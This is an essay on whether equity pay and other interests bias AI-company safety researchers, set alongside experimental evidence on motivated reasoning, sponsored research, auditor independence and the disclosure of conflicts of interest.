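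In his comments on equity, Carlsmith considers several policies without settling on one. Companies could stop giving equity to anyone, or could replace equity with cash for safety staff alone while keeping their total pay comparable. Otherwise, companies could pay safety staff substantially less than other researchers, or people in the field could press safety staff to take large pay cuts voluntarily. Carlsmith notes that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive to people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and he thinks many strong researchers may be like this. Some of them would presumably work on capabilities instead. A researcher with small savings may also be more afraid of losing her job, and Ngo thinks having money helped him overcome his own biases.

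Carlsmith also plans to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level where he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose value. This makes him less dependent on his salary, which being paid in cash would not do.

Another commenter proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and enormously beneficial, removing the reward for a reckless success. But someone would have to judge whether that condition had been met, and a researcher who thought her company was the most careful could still conclude that it should win the race.

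### Why a pledge may leave the bias in place

Since a gift of shares rises and falls with their price, the form of a pledge affects how much of the bias it removes. Take again a researcher with $10 million in stock whose public warning would take 10% off the price. Leaving aside tax and any company match, the loss depends on what she has done with half of her holding:

- If she has pledged half of her shares but still holds them, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $500,000.
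- If she has pledged a fixed $5 million, the charities lose nothing and she loses the whole $1 million.
- If a charity has already received half of the shares and sold them, it loses nothing and she loses $500,000.

Only selling the shares reduces the total at risk. Making a pledge legally binding stops her from changing her mind about giving, but it doesn't reduce her interest in the share price.

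Before the listing, contracts generally barred Anthropic's staff from borrowing against their shares or selling them outside occasional approved sales. One employee believed that many colleagues who could sell had used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, because doing so could let them donate much more later if the price rose. If so, the wish to give more led them to increase their stake in the company.

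The Anthropic employee who said that equity hardly affected their decisions had considered two ways to show outsiders that it did not bias them. They could irrevocably commit all of their equity to donations, or refuse it, which would have been much more convincing.

Pledges can also affect the plans of people outside the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expected a surge in donations after a stock market listing. He said he would probably donate before then because he thought his money would do more good. The article disclosed that Kaufman had donated to Transformer's publisher.

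### Moving the judgment outside the company

An outside evaluator who owns no shares in an AI company has no equity to lose by reporting a danger. But she usually needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company may prefer evaluators who cause less trouble. In a discussion of such arrangements, one participant thought working externally largely solved the problem of a company controlling how people see the research. Another expected most of the conflict of interest to remain when a large company gives a small organisation or an individual access.

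The pressure depends partly on how easily an evaluator can do without any one company. Losing one would take away a fifth of her access if she works with five, but all of it if she works with only one. A legal right to test models would help more, though she might still hope for a job at one of the companies. She would also know less than the staff about which internal results to ask for.

### The question about the stock going to zero

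Anthropic tries to find out during hiring whether applicants would put its mission ahead of its share price. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* described the culture interview that all candidates go through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

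Candidates can rehearse an answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The founder of one coaching company called this a sensible investment if it raises a salary by $200,000. A Blind user reported telling an interviewer honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer did not seem to like this answer. If interviewers often react this way, the question favours both people who don't care about the money and people who have learned to say they don't.

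The question may also make costly proposals from managers easier to accept, if all employees know from the start that their shares could become worthless for safety reasons.

The company could offer each safety applicant either equity or its current value in cash, and that choice would be harder to fake than a stated reason. Some would take the cash because they doubted the company's prospects or wanted to buy a house, but they would still have no shares to protect. Applicants may have little chance to arrange this themselves, since Axios reports that Anthropic does not negotiate its offers.

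### The argument for staying

Bengio's remedy could make the companies more dangerous if the most careful people are the ones who leave. One commenter in a discussion of such departures expected the average replacement to be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks. The commenter guessed that if only worried researchers quit, AI progress might slow by 1% while the field's awareness of risk fell by 10%. The companies would then disclose less about accidents and support regulation less.

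Another participant answered that this comparison leaves out what people do after they leave. A former employee can campaign against the company, and this participant thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. Both sides rely on the kind of counterfactual that Ngo distrusts.

The effect of one departure also depends on who remains. Someone who had talked to many people who left leading AI companies over their lack of caution said they usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but did not apply this to Anthropic, which has many. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. But he does not think people who want to slow AI down must work outside the companies. A company can set an example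 in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and its staff can press it to do so.

In September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a writer on the forum LessWrong pleaded with company staff to stay rather than resign in protest, to refuse to do harmful work, and to make the company decide whether to fire them. The writer argued that executives want staff and investors to see them as thoughtful, so firing a respected colleague for a moral objection would hurt their image. Executives might negotiate instead, and other employees would learn that they could refuse too. The writer also thought open refusal would be more credible than resignation, because it would put a person's future jobs and funding at greater risk.

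Commenters doubted that a company would fire a protester. It could instead move them to an unimportant job and wait for a mistake. Commenters also said that managers rarely ask safety staff to do anything obviously wrong. They usually ask for ordinary safety work whose overall effect is in dispute, and refusing that would be hard to explain to a journalist. One commenter added that anyone can verify a resignation, but outsiders cannot easily check whether someone who stays is refusing certain tasks, arguing internally and giving away their salary. A researcher could easily use such a plan to rationalize keeping her job.

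People who leave and people who stay can also support each other. Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that important colleagues of Coxon who had stayed at the company publicly shared his fear of a race ending in disaster. Coxon could draw attention to the concern by leaving, and they could confirm that people inside the company had it too.

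An OpenAI employee described a more precise way to stay. Their personal pledge would have ruled out directly improving RLHF, training models to be "helpful, honest and harmless", and working on model specs. They reported never having done any of these at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. Colleagues could check this without estimating what would have happened otherwise. But the pledge would also have ruled out the job Carlsmith took. Another participant in the discussion thought future alignment techniques would improve capabilities just as RLHF did, so researchers who avoided all such work would have to give up much of alignment research.

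paulb, in *paulb's quick takes*, suggests staying and trying to slow progress in ways that are not obvious. This would make it much harder to trust what safety researchers say. If managers and readers came to expect secret obstruction, they would have reason to doubt honest researchers' accounts of their own work too.

Some company staff say privately that they are staying so that they can warn the public when a disaster is close. A critic of working at these companies doubts this will go as planned. The company may show the most important evidence only to senior people. An employee who raises the alarm once may never see sensitive work again, so she has a good reason to wait for clearer evidence, which may never come. If she has unvested shares, she also has a financial reason to wait, and she may not know herself which reason is keeping her there. She could make this easier to judge by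 writing down now what evidence would be enough for her to speak out, and leaving a copy with someone outside the company.

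## Does stating reasons reduce bias? Experimental evidence

A written promise to speak out, like a stated crux, helps only if its author still acts on it when the time comes. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to whether people do, but mostly with students and survey volunteers, and on questions that have little to do with AI.

### Confident reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

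Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported later, they detected at most 26%. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

Three raters then scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations of swapped choices scored the same as the others. This supports the sceptics, because a sincere and confident explanation can give reasons that did not produce the choice, and someone who has only the explanation may be unable to tell.

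This doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. Participants may have described their real reasons when the photographs weren't swapped. Even after a swap, a few still gave their original reason, such as praising a woman's smile when she looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Choosing between two strangers' faces is also quick and unimportant.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions, using a paper questionnaire that reversed some of the statements people had just rated. About 69% of participants missed at least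 one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had marked.

A safety researcher would notice if someone swapped her job for another, but she could remember what she chose and still be wrong about why. Writing down their reasons beforehand would have helped the people in these experiments. Someone who had written "I'll pick whoever is smiling" could have compared that with the photo of a solemn face in her hand.

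### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Company safety researchers make arguments as part of their job, so professional philosophers are a closer match than people choosing jam. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem. In one case, a bystander flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path.

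People who read the pushing case first tended to condemn both pushing and flipping the switch. People who read the switch case first tended to accept flipping the switch but still condemned pushing. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two acts as morally equal when pushing came first, compared with 54% when the switch came first. The shift was about as large as it was among non-philosophers, and no smaller among the 91 respondents who had a philosophy PhD and claimed competence in ethics.

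At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. This principle would justify treating the two cases differently. In a blog post on the results, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. When the order of a second pair of puzzles influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Non-philosophers' answers about the principle did not depend on the order of the trolley cases.

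Schwitzgebel thinks the philosophers here used their skill mainly to choose principles that fit judgments produced by something else. If he is right, two professors could publish different, well-defended principles just because they read two paragraphs in a different order. This result was the best early evidence for the sceptics' view that training in argument improves people's justifications more than their judgments.

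The pair then tried to remove the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others, but the effect of order was no smaller. It was also no smaller among people who were familiar with the puzzles, or who claimed to have expertise or to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when the cases came in one order and 56% when they came in the other.

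They also tested framing with a hypothetical disaster expected to kill hundreds of people. Participants chose between saving some of the people for certain and gambling on saving all of them. When the options were worded as deaths, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, but only 32% did when the same options were worded as lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

However, the result about principles did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers were both in the condition closest to the original experiment and unfamiliar with the earlier research, too few for a fair comparison. There was a smaller shift of the same kind. Among philosophers who saw a version in which the victim fell through a trapdoor, 32% later said that harming someone in person was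 morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who saw the bystander push him by hand.

There is good evidence that irrelevant factors influence experts' judgments, and later research has confirmed it, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). The evidence that experts then pick principles to match those judgments is weaker. None of the philosophers stood to gain from either answer, so the experiments didn't test how much wanting a particular conclusion would have swayed them.

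### Whether ability protects people

Kulveit's claim that intelligent people simply produce smarter justifications has a famous experiment behind it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. One version described patients with a skin rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
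|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column was not in the original, and the problem is hard without it. Patients who didn't use the cream were more likely to recover, but a hasty reader will conclude that the cream works, because more patients got better with it than without it and most who used it improved. Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong.

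Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives. They used a nine-question test to measure numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a willingness to use it.

Highly numerate people did better than less numerate people on the skin cream question, whatever their politics, but on the gun question they did much better mainly when the correct answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. The gap was 25 points for less numerate partisans, which suggests that the partisans better able to find the right answer were more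 biased.

But the difference between those gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been quite small. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four earlier attempts to reproduce the result. All four succeeded, though Kahan and Peters ran one of them themselves. In their own experiment on immigration policy, with 746 mostly British participants, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues did not find more polarization among the highly numerate.

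Persson and colleagues then ran a larger test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), fixing their plan of analysis before they saw the data. They found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that this tendency grew steadily with numeracy. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with the replication, describes it as not having reproduced Kahan's finding. Others call the replication's results mixed.

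Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered a remaining defence of the original study, which was that failed replications had used small or unrepresentative samples. They checked with a member of Kahan's team that their representative American panel was suitable, then gave 2,355 people from it the problem, using five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, only the less numerate half showed a clear political bias.

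Stagnaro and colleagues' results roughly support the view that more numerate people are more accurate overall, but lose as much accuracy as less numerate people when the truth is unwelcome. In an invented example, less numerate people get 45% of welcome answers right and 36% of unwelcome ones, while more numerate people get 60% and 51%, so both groups lose nine percentage points. This pattern supports Kulveit's claim that intelligence doesn't remove the influence of incentives, and counts against the stronger claim that it increases that influence. A reader can reasonably trust a highly able researcher more than a less able one, but should make the same allowance for each one's interests.

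Whether reflection contributes to politically motivated reasoning or helps people overcome it is still contested, according to the summary of a preregistered study from November 2025 listed in NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers*.

Cognitive ability does not seem to make people better at noticing their own bias. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied a sample that included 482 undergraduates. They described several common biases, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, and asked students how prone they and other students were to each. Most rated themselves as less prone than others, which is called the bias blind spot. Students who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots as large as other students' or slightly larger.

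West and his colleagues also found that students with no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Admitting bias therefore doesn't show that a company researcher is less biased than one who denies it.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The results so far mostly favour the sceptics, but in most of these experiments people explained themselves however they liked. Supporters of the norm want more specific explanations that include what would count against the speaker's view. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tested something close to this with people playing opponents in a lawsuit.

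In these experiments, pairs of participants read the file of a real case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to settle. Plaintiffs tended to predict much higher awards than defendants did, although both had read the same file. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

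*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling participants about this bias and asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating reduced it. According to a review Babcock and Loewenstein published the same year, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $21,783 in 26 pairs without this intervention, and 35% of those pairs failed to settle. In 23 pairs who had listed their weaknesses, the average difference was $4,674 and 4% failed to settle.

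The review also describes two interventions that did not help. Telling people about the bias, without asking them for a list, did not bring their predictions closer together, though it made them better at anticipating their opponent's. Asking them to write a persuasive essay for the other side did not lead to more settlements. The list itself therefore seems to have reduced the bias. This is the best laboratory evidence for the first position, and it is fairly specific about what helps. A company researcher who warns readers that she might be biased, or writes a fluent summary of her critics' views, may do less to correct her judgment than if she listed the specific facts that count against her.

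The evidence from practising lawyers is less hopeful. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys with cases heading for trial to state a minimum goal and how confident they were of reaching it, then compared these forecasts with the results. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them for reasons why they might fall short did not improve their forecasts. A guest post on the legal blog Disputing also reports no improvement from considering a case's weaknesses, and suggests that mediators and other outsiders can help temper lawyers' hopes.

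The lawyers may have differed from the students because they had worked on their cases for months and already knew the weaknesses, whereas students who had just read a file could still discover some. A safety researcher who has spent years answering critics is more like the lawyers in this respect.

In a third experiment, some participants considered alternatives before answering. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 Brown University students problems like Kahan's. Half first saw several competing interpretations of the data and picked the best. Without this step, the more numerate students did 25 points better when the correct answer suited their politics. The step reduced that gap to 3 points and raised their overall accuracy from 43% to 68%.

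Less numerate students' bias also shrank, from 26 points to 11, but their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%, so their bias may have shrunk partly because they got nearly everything wrong. The sample was small, almost all the students were liberal, and about a third of the numerate students who saw the interpretations suspected that the experiment was about bias. Still, the result supports the first position, but only for people who understand the alternatives. It may also explain why reflection did so little for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers. They were told to think of other ways to describe each case, but nobody showed them one or checked that they had done it.

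### Explaining how instead of why

Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) expected people to become more moderate if they explained how a policy works instead of giving reasons for supporting it. They asked Americans about policies such as a flat tax or cap-and-trade for carbon emissions. In one experiment, some participants explained step by step how a policy would produce its effects, while others listed their reasons for favouring or opposing it. Those who explained the steps realised that they understood less than they had thought and took less extreme positions, but those who listed reasons did not become more moderate.

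This would have helped supporters of the norm. They could have asked a researcher to explain how her tests lead to a safer model, from the first result to the final decision, and expected her to become less confident wherever she couldn't fill in a step.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) then failed to reproduce the main result in three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported that they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were as extreme as before. Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce an older finding, that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly.

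The older finding supports the sceptics. It suggests that a researcher who writes a long public defence of her job may end up more convinced than when she began, even if she persuades no readers. The part of Fernbach's result that held up is still useful, because an explanation with missing steps shows readers where to ask questions. But they can't count on the explanation to change its author's mind.

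### Reasons given afterwards and criteria fixed beforehand

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to judge applicants for a job as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied whether each was a man or a woman. Participants thought education mattered more for the job when the man was educated, and being streetwise mattered more when he was streetwise. They did not rate men as having more of either quality. Each participant could give a respectable reason for preferring the man, and nobody could have found the bias by looking at one participant alone.

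In a further experiment, the preference for men disappeared among participants who had to say which qualifications mattered before they learned the applicant's sex. This is the most direct evidence for Ngo's proposal, because participants gave the same kind of reasons in both conditions and only the timing changed. But it is one experiment with a small sample.

An earlier experiment with the motorcycle case supports the same conclusion. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) told some participants which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned afterwards. The second group could not read the evidence in their own side's favor because they did not yet know which side they were on.

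In both experiments, people judged more fairly if they decided how to weigh the evidence before they knew which conclusion it would favour. Writing the reasons down was not enough by itself. The people in the face experiment explained themselves after they had seen the outcome, when they could fit their reasons to it. A researcher who writes an essay about why she took her job is also explaining a choice she has already made.

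Suppose there are five plausible signs that a safety team is useful, such as delayed releases, fixes to models, published research, new staff and praise from outsiders. Suppose the team is actually useless, but each sign has an independent 50% chance of looking good in a given year by luck. If the researcher names one sign in January, she has a 50% chance of being able to claim success in December. If she waits until December and picks whichever sign looks best, her chance is 97%. She can do this without saying anything false, and she may sincerely believe that the sign she picked was always the important one.

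Choosing a criterion in advance works less well if the researcher already knows what the result will be. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did not know whether their criteria would favour a man, but someone who has worked at a company for three years can guess which criteria it will meet. The researcher could avoid this problem by letting a critic choose among several criteria she considers fair, or by setting a criterion for a kind of decision the company has never faced.

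A safety researcher can't go back and set criteria for a job she has already accepted, so any account she gives of why she joined comes after the decision, however honest she is. But she can still set criteria for whether to stay next year, and these deserve more weight than her account of why she joined.

### From students to experts

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, and participants could forget about them afterwards. A senior safety researcher may have spent ten years on one approach, trained other people in it and defended it in public. This could make her less biased than the participants, because she knows the subject and has seen predictions fail. It could also make her more biased, because she has much more to lose by changing her mind.

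Expertise alone does not seem to protect people much against framing and order effects. Besides their own results, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 experiment in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing than college students, and a 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant. They also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on tests of reflective reasoning, so the experts in their own experiments were not simply careless. But these effects arise within minutes, when people aren't expecting them. A researcher deciding whether to resign can take months, talk to friends and look for evidence, and none of these experiments gave people that chance.

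The closest evidence on working researchers is more favourable to the first position. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) studied how 1,096 psychologists changed their beliefs about well-known findings when other teams tried to reproduce them. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* reports that the psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, but less than a statistical model implied they should have if they trusted the new results. It found no evidence that psychologists with a personal investment in a finding were less willing to change their minds about it.

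These psychologists had said beforehand how they would respond to a result, and on average they responded that way. Ngo asks AI researchers to do something similar, but the psychologists' task was easier. The replications produced a clear number on a known date, independent teams ran them, and psychologists could come to doubt a finding without losing their jobs, colleagues or savings.

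## How money biases experts, and whether disclosure helps

In medicine, researchers can measure what happens when experts have money at stake by comparing the findings of drug studies paid for by the manufacturer with those paid for by governments, universities and charities.

### Sponsored drug trials

Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported favourable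 results and half drew favourable conclusions, the shares for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The sponsored trials did as well as other trials on most standard checks, such as following up patients, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment, so a reviewer who looked only for bad methods would have missed the bias.

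The sponsor may have introduced the bias earlier, by choosing the question. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists this among the possible sources of bias, along with the design, the analysis and the selective reporting of good results. For instance, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, and careful doctors could then run that trial without mistakes. Similarly, an AI company's safety team could run an excellent test for a danger that its model was never likely to show. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with bias, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

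Some of the bias was in how studies were written up. In sponsored studies, conclusions agreed with results less often than in other studies, though only six papers had examined this.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows a similar pattern in newer research. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Openness about methods made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials whose full protocol was available and in 84% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance.

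A reader who knows who sponsored a study, and knows the average effect of sponsorship, still can't correct that study's result, because the correction depends on whether the extra good results come from drugs that work or drugs that don't. Suppose that half of a group of drugs work, and that independent trials give good results for 60% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A good result then raises a reader's confidence in a drug from 50% to 67%. Suppose also that sponsorship makes good results 1.27 times as common overall. If it does this equally for both kinds of drug, a good result should still raise the reader's confidence to 67%. If all the extra good results come from drugs that don't work, it should raise it only to about 52%.

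### Reviews of the same evidence

The effect was far larger when experts only had to summarize others' findings. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

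Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, and found that only industry ties were associated with its conclusion. The odds ratio was 88, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 477. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely", which is a common misreading of odds ratios. By the percentages above, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

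These authors had access to much the same published research, so the difference must have come mostly from which studies they used and how they read them. This does not show that money changed their minds. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, just as AI companies may attract people who already think safety work there is useful. Readers get a slanted set of reviews either way, but paying the authors differently would help only if the money had influenced them.

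*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* separately examines the results and conclusions of reviews about artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Of the 22 reviews in which at least one author had ties to the food industry, 18 reached a favourable conclusion but only 4 reported favourable results, so at least 14 reached a more favourable conclusion than their results supported. Of the nine reviews by authors without such ties, one reached a favourable conclusion and none reported favourable results.

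Readers could have caught much of this bias by reading the results and skipping the conclusion. Similarly, they can give the test scores in an AI company's safety report more weight than the summary. This doesn't work for a researcher's claim that her job does more good than harm, because that claim is nearly all conclusion. When she explains her job, she can select and interpret evidence as freely as someone writing a review, so the modest effect in drug trials may understate how far her interests could sway her.

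### How auditors come to approve bad accounts

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, but the companies hire and pay them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe how an honest auditor might go wrong over four years:

1. She lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow.
2. The client goes slightly further. If she objected now, she would have to explain why she had not objected before, so she looks away.
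3. She approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit.
4. She and the client are now covering up what they have done.

They suggest that this partly explains why the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They call the process "moral seduction" and think that most professionals do not notice it happening. A safety team could end up in the same position if it accepted shortened testing for one model and then had to justify asking for more time on the next.

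On this account, investigators should rarely find a memo that proves bad intent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for one in 2000, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had found a single audit tainted by consulting fees. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor who is unaware of her bias would never write such a memo. They may be right, but the lack of such evidence also makes their theory hard to test on individual cases. Studies of whether high consulting fees led to worse audits had produced conflicting results. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and gathering more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk.

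Their account also bears on the explicit-reasoning norm. They expect people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views, such as a boss or a client, to look for reasons that audience will like. People think more self-critically when they answer to experts whose respect they need and whose opinions they can't guess. If so, a researcher who writes for her managers, or for a forum whose opinions she knows well, may reason worse because she has to explain herself. An unfamiliar expert with no known position would be a better reader. Reviewers can also be overruled, as happened at Arthur Andersen, whose leaders rejected advice on Enron from the internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards.

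Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hired them. They gave five difficult accounting cases to each of 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half were told that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. More experienced auditors did no better.

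This gap is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. But the client was imaginary, and nobody stood to earn anything from it. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

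In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and could earn $3 if it was close to the estimate of a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers had nothing to gain by slanting these private estimates, so they probably believed them.

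The advisers knew that their role might have affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers guessed that it had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. A researcher who says she has already allowed for her own bias may have underestimated it about as badly.

How the experimenters paid the advisers made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some advisers earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for more business from the client, but even those who received a fixed fee leaned towards their own side. This supports the Anthropic employee who thought that the people around them biased them more than their equity did. It also suggests that safety staff paid in cash would still tend to see things their company's way. However, only 56 people acted as advisers, and they were playing for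 a few dollars, so the experiment doesn't show whether $10 million in stock would have biased them more.

### Telling people about the conflict

Carlsmith told his readers that he was taking equity and gave his reasons. Professions from medicine to finance rely on this kind of disclosure, assuming that people who know about a conflict of interest can correct for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that assumption with jars of coins. Some students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely. Others, the estimators, saw it for ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned money by guessing the value accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers wanted a high guess were told so, in large type just below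 the suggestion. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the averages for 147 students and six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser wants an accurate guess | Adviser wants a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser wants a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
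| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggested figures by $4. Estimators moved further from the suggestions they read, but not by enough to offset the increase, and their errors grew. Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect listeners to discount their advice, and raise their figure to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

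A flaw in the coin experiment was that most people underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. Cain ran another version in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time, estimators significantly discounted the advice when the conflict was disclosed, but still too little.

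People have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figure. Similarly, a reader who knows that a researcher holds equity may still start from the researcher's estimate of the danger and adjust it only slightly.

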